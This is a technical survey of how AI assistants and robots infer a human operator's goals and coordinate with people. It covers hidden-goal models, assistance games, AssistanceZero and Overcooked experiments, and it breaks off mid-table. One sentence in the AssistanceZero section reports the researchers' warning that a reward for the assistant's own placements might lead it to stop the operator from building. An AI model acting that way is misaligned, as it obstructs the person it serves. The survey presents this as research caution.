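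A planner could instead learn how an operator chooses between robots and imitate those choices. Dahiya and colleagues mention work of this kind and contrast it with their own, which optimizes a measure of the whole team's performance. Costen and colleagues object that imitation assumes the operator chose the right robots. Guillet, Grand and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative*, let people intervene in the bidding that robots use to divide up tasks. However, an intervention alone doesn't show whether the operator knows something about the robots or wants something that the reward leaves out.

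## Assistants that must infer the operator's goal

The planners for shared operators can learn how skilled a person is, but they are given the team's goal from the start. An assistant, here an agent that helps one operator, often has to infer the goal from what the operator does. For example, a program that offers shortcuts through a tree of folders isn't told which file the operator wants. Planning is still possible, and one very simple assistant has a proven bound on its regret, but each of these results needs an assumption about how people's actions reflect their goals.

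### A belief over a list of goals

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, call their model a hidden-goal Markov decision process. The operator starts by picking a goal $g$ from a finite list. The operator and the assistant then take turns. Both see the whole state, and the assistant also sees every action the operator takes, but it never sees the goal. The model includes the probability $\pi(a \mid s,g)$ that an operator with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Operators don't have to act optimally, as long as these probabilities describe them correctly. After each action, the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

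$$P(g \mid \text{history}, a) \propto P(g \mid \text{history})\;\pi(a \mid s,g).$$

Suppose the operator wants one of eight equally likely folders, four under "Projects" and four under "Archive", and takes the correct branch 95% of the time. When the operator opens "Projects", the assistant's probability for each folder there rises from 0.125 to 0.2375, and its probability for each folder under "Archive" falls to 0.0125.

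In the worst case, planning for such an assistant is not much easier than general planning with partial information, even though the goal is the only hidden part of the state and never changes. Fern and colleagues prove that finding an optimal plan is PSPACE-complete, even if every action is deterministic. The hard cases in their proof are unusual, because the operator's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Real operators usually reveal their goals much earlier, by heading towards them.

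### Why eight goals allow at most three refusals

This suggests looking for conditions under which a simple assistant does well. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) had already proposed a suitable model, the helper-action MDP. Before each of the operator's actions, the assistant offers help with one particular action, such as opening one of several doors. The model assumes that

- the operator can pursue the goal competently without help;
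- the operator accepts an offer whenever the offered action suits the goal;
- an unsuitable offer does no harm, because the operator can ignore it.

Each accepted offer scores 1. The operator would accept every offer from an assistant that knew the goal, so the regret is the number of refusals.

Optimal planning is PSPACE-complete here too, but a short-sighted rule does nearly as well. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that are consistent with everything the operator has done so far. It then offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their initial probabilities. It never looks ahead, and it never makes an offer just to learn something. Its expected regret is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of the initial uncertainty:

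$$H = -\sum_g P(g)\,\log_2 P(g).$$

The proof shows that every refusal teaches the assistant a lot:

1. Suppose the offered action suits at least half of the remaining probability. A refusal rules out all of those goals, so at most half remains.
2. Suppose instead that it suits less than half. No other action suits more, because the assistant offers the best one. Whatever the operator does instead therefore suits less than half, and the assistant can rule out the rest.
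3. After $n$ refusals, the remaining goals have a total initial probability of at most $2^{-n}$.
4. The true goal always remains, so its initial probability is at most $2^{-n}$. This gives $n \le \log_2 (1/P(g))$, and the average of that limit over all goals is the entropy.

With eight equally likely goals, the operator refuses at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ offers, however long the task takes. In a task with twenty steps, the operator therefore accepts at least 17. Fern and colleagues also construct a problem in which no assistant can average fewer than half as many refusals as this bound allows. With eight goals, the operator chooses three times between two equally likely branches, so any assistant guesses wrong 1.5 times on average.

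If some goals are more common than others, the bound is lower. With one goal at probability 0.65 and seven at 0.05 each, the entropy is 1.92. If the assistant assumes those probabilities when all eight goals are in fact equally likely, the bound rises to 3.86, because a wrong prior adds a penalty that grows with the error. An assistant that knows nothing about the probabilities can treat all goals as equally likely, which keeps the bound at three refusals whatever the true distribution.

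The bound is unusually strong for such a simple rule, largely because of the assumptions about the operator. If the operator mistakenly refuses a suitable offer, the assistant permanently rules out the true goal. The model also doesn't penalize wrong offers, although people in the study by Mannem and colleagues found a robot less helpful when it interrupted them.

Fern and colleagues therefore used a more forgiving method in their experiments. It keeps a probability for every goal and assumes only that operators tend to choose better actions:

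$$\pi(a \mid s,g) \propto \exp\bigl(K\,Q(a,s,g)\bigr),$$

where $Q$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then acting optimally, and a larger $K$ means fewer mistakes. The assistant starts with this formula and adjusts it to the habits of the person it is helping.

In one test, twelve graduate students fetched objects on a grid of 49 squares with doors between them, and the assistant tried to open the right door before each move. Two versions of the assistant saved 51% and 55% of the actions that an optimal player would need without help. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. The savings stayed around 50% even when the students took roundabout routes. In simulations, having the assistant look three steps ahead raised the savings from 54% to 62% but increased the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds.

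### An operator who acts in order to teach

In the hidden-goal model, the operator is part of the environment and has fixed habits. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the operator as a second decision-maker, who may act differently because the assistant is watching. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone who acts optimally and alone. In the cooperative version (CIRL), the operator and the assistant receive the same reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, where $a^H$ is the operator's action and $a^R$ is the assistant's. Both see the state $s$ and each other's actions, but only the operator knows $\theta$, which describes what the operator wants. Researchers now usually call this model an assistance game.

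An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP with two members, so it could be as hard as the worst problems of that kind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it is much easier, by reducing it to a problem with a single decision-maker:

1. Imagine a coordinator who sees the state and all past actions but not $\theta$.
2. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action. It gives the operator a rule that names an action for every possible $\theta$.
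3. The operator looks up the true $\theta$ in the rule and takes that action.
4. The coordinator sees the action and updates its belief about $\theta$.

The coordinator's problem is a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the world state and $\theta$, so the number of states is $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$, where $\Theta$ is the set of possible values of $\theta$. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state must also include everything each member has privately observed, and the number of such histories grows exponentially with time. Here the operator's only private information is $\theta$, which never changes, so the assistant can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about $\theta$.

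The coordinator still has many rules to choose from. On the repair floor described earlier, eight possible goals would raise the number of states from 2,304 to 18,432 if both members could see the whole floor. A rule for the operator assigns one of seven actions to each of the eight goals, so there are $7^8$ possible rules, or about 5.8 million. Combined with the assistant's seven actions, that makes about 40 million choices at every step.

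According to *NOPA* (2023), which describes a home assistant, research on assistants that don't know the operator's goal commonly assumes that both the operator and the assistant see the whole world state. If each sees only part of it, the assistant must also estimate what the operator has seen, and the problem is again a general Dec-POMDP.

No real coordinator is necessary, because each member can work out the coordinator's instructions from what both have seen. But this works only if the operator knows the joint plan and follows it, and the best plan may ask the operator to do something that looks like a mistake. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the operator makes two items, either paperclips or staples, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so that the operator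 slightly prefers staples, and the assistant takes the operator for an expert who simply makes the most valuable items:

| Operator makes | Assistant concludes that | Assistant makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5 | 90 staples | 46.92 |
| one of each | $\theta$ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 51 |

Making one of each lowers the value of the operator's own work from 1.02 to 1.00 but raises the total by about 4. In the optimal plan, the operator makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). At the lower limit, 92 staples are worth the same as 51 of each.

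Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 500 operators who taught a robot which places on a map were valuable. Operators who chose a path to teach the robot did better than those who went straight to the best place and stayed there. The robot learned best when it expected the operator to make some mistakes. If it expected perfect behaviour, many different goals led to the same path, so it learned less from the path.

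These results give people a good reason to teach, but don't show that people will teach as the plan requires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it clearly infeasible to program both the operator and the assistant to follow a coordinated plan, and suggest using the theory to train people to teach better. An operator who ignores the plan and makes two staples can lose up to 5 of the 51 units of value.

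### Signals that an assistant can misread

Misreading the operator's goal can do more damage than this. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which the operator cannot correct the assistant. They are building one of two shapes from four blocks. The operator places the first block and the assistant puts another on top. The next block has to go at the side for shape A, but it can go at the side or on top for shape B, where an operator working alone would be equally likely to choose either.

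If the assistant interprets a block at the side as the choice of a lone expert, its belief in shape A rises from $b$ to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

For example, a belief of 0.3 in shape A rises to 0.46. Shape B still seems more likely, so the assistant completes it. If the operator puts the block on top, the result is also shape B. An operator who wants shape A therefore can't get it if the assistant's initial belief in shape B is above two thirds. Assuming a more rational operator doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes perfect play.

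Alternatively, the assistant can interpret the operator's actions as deliberate signals. An operator who wants shape B can show this unambiguously by placing the block on top, so the assistant takes a block at the side to mean shape A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games, this reasoning gives each goal an action that identifies it. The assistant can then infer the goal from a single action, and the resulting plan is optimal for the whole game.

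An operator who wants shape B and casually puts the block at the side may now get shape A. Other researchers had already objected that such assistants depend heavily on whether people intend their actions as signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the assistant at least responds more readily to what the operator does, so an operator who sees it going wrong can redirect it. This is an advantage, but operators can use it only if they know how the assistant will interpret their actions.

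A team that meets the same kind of problem repeatedly could learn its signals along the way. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves regret bounds for such learning, but also shows that they depend on how the operator's preferences arise. Suppose the operator has three possible preferences but only two actions, so at most two preferences can have their own signal. If each new preference can depend on what the team has learned so far, it can always be one the team is likely to get wrong. The team then succeeds less than half the time, while the best fixed set of signals would have succeeded two times in three, so the regret stays at or above 1/6 per round however long the team learns. The proofs therefore assume that preferences don't react to the team's behaviour, which is false if the operator wants something different because of what the assistant has just done.

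### A building game with $10^{400}$ goals

Earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach up to a building game based on Minecraft, in which an assistant that can't see the design helps a person build a house. The space has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (including air), and there are over $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block scores 1 and each wrong one −1, whether the person or the assistant makes it.

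Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the operator and train the assistant to work with it, which turns the game into a POMDP. They first tried PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method. Early in training, the assistant's guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. In one variation, the assistant earned reward only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous because it may give an assistant a reason to stop the operator from building.

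AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. A neural network reads the history of the session and predicts which block belongs at each position and what the operator will do next. A tree search then simulates different actions by the assistant, samples the operator's likely responses and scores the results by averaging over the predicted goals. During training, the network learns to recommend the actions the search favours. After training, the assistant performs as well without the search.

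This table gives results with two simulated operators on houses that the assistants had not seen in training. The simpler operator only copies recorded human actions, while the stronger one also plans ahead. The assistants in the last two rows before AssistanceZero learned to predict or imitate people, much as language models do:

| Simulated operator | Assistant | House completed | Operator's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
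|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Simpler | best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Simpler | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Stronger | none | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Stronger | trained to predict the operator | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Stronger | also trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Stronger | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

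The choice of simulated operator matters because the assistant learns to interpret that operator's actions. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight operator models with recordings of five people. Models that only tried to maximize reward predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people did. After five minutes, one had finished 96% of the house, while people had finished 42%. A model that copied recorded actions predicted people well but had finished only 17%. A model that combined imitation with planning had finished 44%, and models of this type also seemed to produce the best assistants.

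The assistant trained with that combined model then worked with real people. Each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with three assistants in random order. On a five-point scale, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human player. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, since after a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others that were wrong in the same way.

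This is good evidence that goal inference can work at a large scale, but no theorem limits AssistanceZero's regret. The entropy bound for helper actions doesn't apply, because a wrong block does harm and someone has to remove it. The bound would also be very weak here, since with $10^{400}$ equally likely goals it would allow about 1,329 refusals in a 1,500-step session. The assistant does well because houses have regular shapes and it has learned what houses usually look like.

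### The same behaviour with a different goal

All these assistants choose from a list of goals that the designer supplies. The entropy bound gives no guarantee for a goal with probability zero, because $\log_2(1/P(g))$ is then infinite. Fern and colleagues say it isn't clear how an assistant could learn the list, because goals, unlike states and actions, are never directly observable. They add that a designer can often write a list that is useful though incomplete. In the building game, for example, every goal is a house design, so the list leaves out an operator's wish to build the roof themselves.

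Even with a complete list, an assistant may infer the wrong goal, because people don't always do what serves their goals. Suppose an operator always drives the long way to a depot. The operator may prefer the quiet road, or may not know about the shortcut. The driving looks the same in both cases, so the assistant can't tell from it whether pointing out the shortcut would be helpful or a nuisance.

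Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this ambiguity is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour $p(R)$ and must infer both $R$ and $p$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. More observation doesn't help, since the result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

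Some of the explanations that fit are absurd:

- The person wants nothing, and would act this way whatever they wanted.
- The person's only wish is to do exactly what they do, and they fulfil it perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and always picks the worst possible action.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not exclude these three. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and a short program can turn the behaviour into any of the three, so they are about as simple as any explanation that fits can be. A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it must also record how large each of the person's biases is. The argument for this last claim is informal, and the whole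 comparison assumes a reasonable programming language.

Favoring simpler explanations also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from one in which the person has exactly the opposite goals and plans in exactly the opposite way. In the formula that Fern and colleagues use for near-rational operators, changing the sign of both $K$ and $Q$ leaves $\exp(KQ)$ unchanged for a single choice with no later consequences. An operator who usually picks the better action therefore behaves identically to one who has reversed goals and usually picks the action that is worse by those goals. The assistant can infer the right goal only because the designer has made $K$ positive.

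Without any assumption of this kind, an assistant could do great harm, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the operator's behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann call the necessary assumptions normative, because they state what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't come from observation alone. They don't regard the problem as hopeless, because people often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that a designer could try to identify. The students in the door-opening test got useful help from an assistant that assumed little more than that people usually head towards what they want.

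### Asking, advising and modelling mistakes

Asking is an obvious way to learn what someone wants, but many practical assistants choose actions by a rule that never gives them a reason to pay for a question. The rule, called QMDP, picks the action with the lowest expected cost,

$$\sum_g P(g \mid \text{history})\;Q_g(s,a),$$

where $Q_g(s,a)$ is now the cost of taking action $a$ and then acting optimally for a known goal $g$. The formula treats the goal as if it will become known after the next step. Waiting a moment then seems to bring the same knowledge as asking, without the cost of a question. Fern and colleagues, who use this rule, expect that a small amount of look-ahead would be enough to make asking worthwhile. They did not include questions in their experiments.

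The QMDP rule is still fairly cautious. Suppose two goals have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A fast route costs 5 if the first goal is the true one, but 100 if the second is, because it makes the second unreachable. A slower route costs 7 for either. The expected costs are 43 and 7, so the assistant takes the slower route. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), which uses both instructions and actions as evidence of the goal, compares this rule with picking one goal at random according to its probability. The random method is less safe in cases like this, because it would take the fast route 60% of the time. But on one test problem where the inferred goals were inaccurate, QMDP failed, while the random method sometimes helped by chance.

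*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers an operator who can state the entire reward function in one message. Before the message arrives, the best assistant balances expected reward against its ability to serve other goals later. This is a good reason to avoid irreversible actions while the goal is uncertain. However, a complete reward function is a lot to ask of an operator, who on the repair floor would have to list 2,304 numbers, one for each state.

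Ordinary language is easier for the operator, but the assistant then needs a model of how people talk. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (Groholski, Gu and Gopalan, 2026) uses a language model to estimate how likely a sentence is under each possible division of the work. Its agent speaks when the entropy of its belief about who is doing what passes a threshold. In a simulated kitchen where both cooks could see everything, talking made little difference, because each could infer the other's task from its actions. When each saw only part of the kitchen, the team finished 18 steps sooner on average with communication than without. Messages carried no penalty and always arrived, and there were only six runs per configuration. The agents only announced who was doing what, so the experiment didn't test asking questions.

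Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to answers, because answering is a kind of behaviour. To learn from an answer, the assistant has to assume that people know what they want and report it accurately. This is often reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

An assistant can try to infer the operator's mistakes along with the goals. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the assistant is uncertain about both the operator's reward and biases, and it gives advice that the operator may refuse. On the drive to the depot, it could suggest the shortcut. Suppose the operator is equally likely to be unaware of the shortcut or to prefer the quiet road, and would accept the suggestion 90% of the time in the first case and 10% of the time in the second. A refusal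 then raises the assistant's belief in a real preference from 0.5 to 0.9. But if the operator distrusts the assistant and would refuse in either case, the refusal carries no information about the road, and an assistant that doesn't model distrust will still raise its belief to 0.9.

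## Experiments with human partners

Experiments with people can reveal errors in an assistant's model of a person that more calculation can't, such as mistaking distrust for a preference. They test adherence, because participants may not act as planned, and the common model, because participants can't look up an agent's policy before they start. Most of these experiments are small games with a joint score, so the rules largely ensure a shared reward.

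### Cooking with a stranger

For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. A game lasts 400 steps. Both cooks see the whole kitchen but cannot talk to each other.

Some agents practised only with other agents. In self-play, an agent practises with a copy of itself. In population-based training, three agents practise with each other, and altered copies of the best replace the worst. Both methods train the two halves of a joint policy together. For comparison, the researchers recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, trained a model to imitate their play, and trained a "human-aware" agent to cook with that model.

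Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each person partnered with only one kind of agent. The human-aware agent scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two.

However, Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games. In some the person did nothing or the game ended early, and in many others the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. With these games included, the lead over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). A guarantee that assumes people adhere to the plan does not cover people who behave this way, but a deployed system would have to work with them.

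Scores can fall even when the unfamiliar partner is another program. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten self-play agents separately in each kitchen and had every agent play with every other. The table shows their average scores with a copy of themselves and with a stranger, first after standard training and then after the wider training described below:

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Copy | Stranger | Copy, wider training | Stranger, wider training |
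|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | avoiding collisions | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | using each cook's better position | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | getting past each other in a ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | neither cook can make soup alone | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | passing onions over a counter | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

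### Why the score falls

In a competitive game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent can only gain from the opponent's mistakes, but when the score is shared, a partner's mistake lowers the result for both. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses an action worth 8 if its partner makes the matching choice. The partner chooses differently, and they score 1, the worst possible result.

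The self-play agents had also learned habits that worked only with copies of themselves. In Asymmetric Advantages they used only the top pot, so an agent could wait there for soup while the person was filling the other pot. In Coordination Ring their play usually relied on both players circling in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people who didn't until those people gave way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the human-aware agent's lead was smaller with people than in simulation because people learn to work around such habits.

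An optimality guarantee does not rule these habits out. The value of a joint policy depends only on situations that can arise when every member follows it, so a method that maximizes value may prescribe poor actions in other situations. One unexpected move by a person can put the team in one of those other situations.

Replanning after every step avoids this problem, but each new plan is still computed as if the partner will move optimally from then on. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that computes a near-optimal joint plan, takes one action, sees what its partner did and plans again. It scored higher with a copy of itself than the learning agents did with theirs, but far lower with a simulated person, because human play is much slower than optimal play.

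The planner did much better when the researchers gave it the simulated person's exact policy. When they gave it a policy learned from the other half of the recorded games, it got stuck in loops and often scored little or nothing. This happened partly because they had removed all randomness from the simulated person to make planning feasible. They also tested the planner in only two kitchens and never with real people. Still, the results show that a plan can be near-optimal with one model of a person and almost useless with a similar one.

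Gessler and colleagues measured how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar situations. They had different agents play together, saved every tenth state, and started new practice games from the saved states. Each agent still practised only with its own copy, so different agents could not settle on shared conventions. This greatly improved play with unfamiliar partners, and they concluded that most of the failures came from poor coverage of possible states. But a gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring, where the agents may still choose conflicting directions around the ring.

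Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation for their own results and thought it unlikely. If it is right, the human-aware agent may have done well partly because its practice partner behaved erratically, not only because that partner resembled a person. Gessler and colleagues tested only agents, so their experiment doesn't show how much each factor matters when the partner is a person.

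Later agents have been better partners. In *CooT* (2025), participants played a warm-up game and then played with seven agents in each of three kitchens, so all the agents could be compared on the same people. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people tried four agents in Coordination Ring. Only CoMeDi, an agent trained to handle several different conventions, scored higher than 3.25, the average with an expert human partner. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and was measured in only one kitchen.

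Gessler and colleagues' OvercookedV2 is harder than the original game because the cooks see different things. Wider training alone wasn't enough, and every method they tried did poorly when partners had to form a convention during the game. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) tests a newer method in one of these kitchens, where only one cook sees the recipe and the other must infer the dish from the ingredients its partner carries.

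An agent that can work with unfamiliar people may still ignore their preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. The agent doesn't adjust to this preference, and the pair make mixed soups that earn no points.

### Working out who is doing what

An agent can also work out its partner's role during the game instead of relying on a joint policy fixed beforehand. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, call their method Bayesian Delegation. It splits a recipe into subtasks and keeps a probability for every allocation $m$ of cooks to subtasks, including those in which several cooks share one. After each step, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

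$$P(m \mid \text{history}) \propto P(m) \prod_t \prod_i P(a_{i,t} \mid s_t, m_i), \qquad P(a \mid s, m_i) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\, Q_{m_i}(s,a)\bigr).$$

Here $m_i$ is the subtask that allocation $m$ gives to cook $i$, and $Q$ measures how well an action serves that subtask. A larger $\beta$ means the agent expects fewer mistakes. The prior $P(m)$ favours subtasks that the cooks can finish quickly.

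Suppose an agent and a person have to chop a tomato and a lettuce. The prior gives 0.3 to each way of taking one each and 0.2 to each way of sharing. The person can step towards either vegetable, and a step the wrong way leaves them two steps further from their target than a step the right way. With $\beta = 1.3$, the value Wang and colleagues used, a person steps the right way with probability $1/(1+e^{-2.6})$, or 0.93. The agent waits at an equal distance from both vegetables while the person takes a first step towards the lettuce. Then the agent steps towards the tomato while the person takes another step towards the lettuce:

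| Allocation | Prior | After the first step | After the next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tomato, person lettuce | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Agent lettuce, person tomato | 0.30 | 0.04 | below 0.01 |
| Both tomato | 0.20 | 0.03 | below 0.01 |
| Both lettuce | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The agent acts on the most probable allocation, so it heads for the tomato after seeing its partner take a single step. Its own step then counts as evidence too, because the agent updates its belief using only what an outside observer could see. A partner who reasons the same way will reach much the same belief, so the two can divide the work without prior agreement.

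Wang and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with a limit of 100 steps. The table gives the average number of steps for teams of one type, and for pairs in which the partner used a different method:

| Method | Two of the same type | Three of the same type | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Equal priors, with updates | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
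| Same priors, no updates | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Never shares a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Ignores the other cooks | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

In teams of two, most of the benefit comes from a good prior, and learning from the partner's behaviour saves only 2.3 steps. It saves 6.8 steps in teams of three, where the cooks can obstruct each other in more ways. In mixed pairs, the lead over the version with equal priors is too small to be meaningful.

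People took part in this research only as observers. Wang and colleagues recruited 60 participants and kept the 45 who had understood the instructions. Each watched six scenes with two agents and made 51 judgements about who was doing what. Of the five methods, Bayesian Delegation gave the probabilities closest to the participants' judgements, although the researchers had chosen $\beta$ to fit those same judgements. The result suggests that people and the agent interpret a cook's movements similarly, and it gives some support to the common model. Nobody cooked with the agent, so the experiment didn't test adherence.

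Wang and colleagues don't prove that the cooks will coordinate. Each agent estimates its action values by random sampling, so two agents that share a subtask may compute different joint plans for it. The agent also gives zero probability to any subtask that can't start yet. If a person walks towards the lettuce to fetch a plate for later, the agent will conclude that they are going to chop the lettuce.

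### Talking while the orders change

Cooks can infer less from each other's movements when they can't see each other. Groholski and colleagues extended Bayesian Delegation to a Dec-POMDP in which each cook sees only its own side of the kitchen and a shared counter, and new orders arrive during the game. The Bayesian update includes an additional factor for what the cooks say.

The agent speaks when the entropy is above 70% of its maximum, which is $\ln 4$, or 1.39, for four allocations. In the tomato and lettuce example, the entropy starts at 1.37, so the agent would speak. After the person's first step it falls to 0.92, or 67% of the maximum, so the agent would stay silent. The update assumes that silence is equally likely under every allocation, so a partner learns nothing from it. By contrast, the operator in the handover plan for easy and hard tasks can take silence to mean "easy".

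Groholski and colleagues tested queues of one to three orders, with a 2.5% chance of a new order at each step until all had arrived. When only part of the kitchen was in view, teams that couldn't talk took 58.5% longer on average. A language model that chose its actions directly, without explicit beliefs, completed none of the test configurations.

No people took part, so these results don't measure human adherence. Both cooks ran the same program and reported their beliefs truthfully. Goals changed only through new orders, all for six types of dish already in the model.

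### Learning whether a person will comply

A person may understand a robot's proposal and still refuse it. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a game in which a person steers a robot across a frozen lake of 64 squares. If the robot steps on a slippery square, it falls into a hole and returns to the start.

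The person and the robot are good at different things. In fog, the person identifies slippery squares with 40% accuracy and the robot with 75%. Elsewhere the person's accuracy is 90% and the robot's is still 75%. The person also has a perfect sensor, but each use costs points. The team's score is

$$80 - \text{steps} - 10 \times \text{falls} - 2 \times \text{sensor uses} + 30 \text{ for reaching the goal}.$$

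After the person chooses a move, the robot can allow it, block it or replace it with another, and may explain why. The person can then go along with the robot or resist.

The first study had 30 participants, 29 of whom were included in the analysis. The robot used a fixed rule to decide when to intervene, but how it intervened varied. Teams scored highest when the robot took control, but most participants liked that style least when it came without an explanation. Most preferred a robot that blocked the move and explained why, although explanations didn't significantly improve scores. A planner that maximized only the score would therefore tend to choose a style that people dislike. Natarajan and colleagues warn that people might eventually stop using such a robot.

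Their adaptive robot estimates how likely the person is to comply. It starts with every probability of compliance equally likely. In the simplest form of the update, after $a$ acceptances and $r$ refusals, its estimate is

$$\frac{a+1}{a+r+2}.$$

Three acceptances and one refusal give an estimate of 0.67, and another refusal lowers it to 0.57. Before each action, the robot simulates 100 possible continuations, using its belief to predict the person's responses. In tests with simulated people on maps of this size, this search scored about 80, while a search of the same length without a model of the person scored about 18.

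For the second study, Natarajan and colleagues recruited 28 new participants and analysed data from 25 of them. Each played two rounds with the adaptive robot, two with the fixed rule and two with an adversarial robot that tried to lower the score. Scores were significantly higher with the adaptive robot than with either alternative. Most participants (68%) preferred the adaptive robot, while 20% preferred the fixed rule and 12% gave no ranking.

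The reported effect size was 0.738 for the score and 0.528 for preferences, though the preference test had a statistical power of only 0.58. A reanalysis in the preprint of *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming* (2024) found that the choice of robot explained 77% of the variance in scores. It also found agreement of 0.824 between the participants' rankings, where 1 means that all rankings were identical. These figures are large partly because one of the three robots was designed to make the team fail, and they don't measure the adaptive robot's advantage over the fixed rule.

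Estimating adherence improves on assuming it, but Natarajan and colleagues prove no bound on the resulting plan's value. Their robot also has an exact model of how moves change the map, and they assume that the person knows the scoring rule and that both the person and the robot use it. A person who refused because they wanted to explore the lake would therefore appear less compliant. The participants came from one university campus and played only two rounds with each robot, too few to show how compliance changes over longer use.

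### Coaching people towards a shared plan

A system can help people follow a better plan instead of adapting to whatever they do. Seo and colleagues took this approach with Socratic, a coaching system, because they didn't expect people to execute an optimal Dec-POMDP policy without error. Socratic monitors the whole scene, infers where each team member intends to go, and interrupts when their intentions are incompatible.

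The experiments used two tasks in which a person works with a robot. Each partner sees only part of the scene, and the two can't communicate. In Movers, they must carry three heavy boxes to a truck, lifting each one together. The score is 150 minus the number of steps they take. In Flood, they have 30 steps to rescue seven people at three sites, one of which they can reach only by repairing a bridge together.

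Forty people first played both tasks, Movers and Flood, and marked where they were heading, which gave 160 recorded games per task. Seo and colleagues trained a model of human behaviour on these games, using only 30% of the marked destinations. When they gave the model a destination, it completed the matching part of the task within 20 steps in 79% of simulations for Movers and 58% for Flood.

The coach uses this model to predict the team's score with its present intentions and with the best combination of intentions. It intervenes if the difference exceeds the penalty for interrupting plus a safety margin. In Movers, the penalty is 1 and the margin is 5, so the predicted gain must be more than 6. Suppose the person and the robot are heading for different boxes, with a predicted score of 80. If going to the same box would raise the predicted score to 88, the coach pauses the game and recommends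 that box. The person can ignore the recommendation.

Seo and colleagues then ran a randomized trial with 30 new participants in each group. Each played three scored rounds of each task:

| | Movers | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with coaching | 90.8 | 6.1 |
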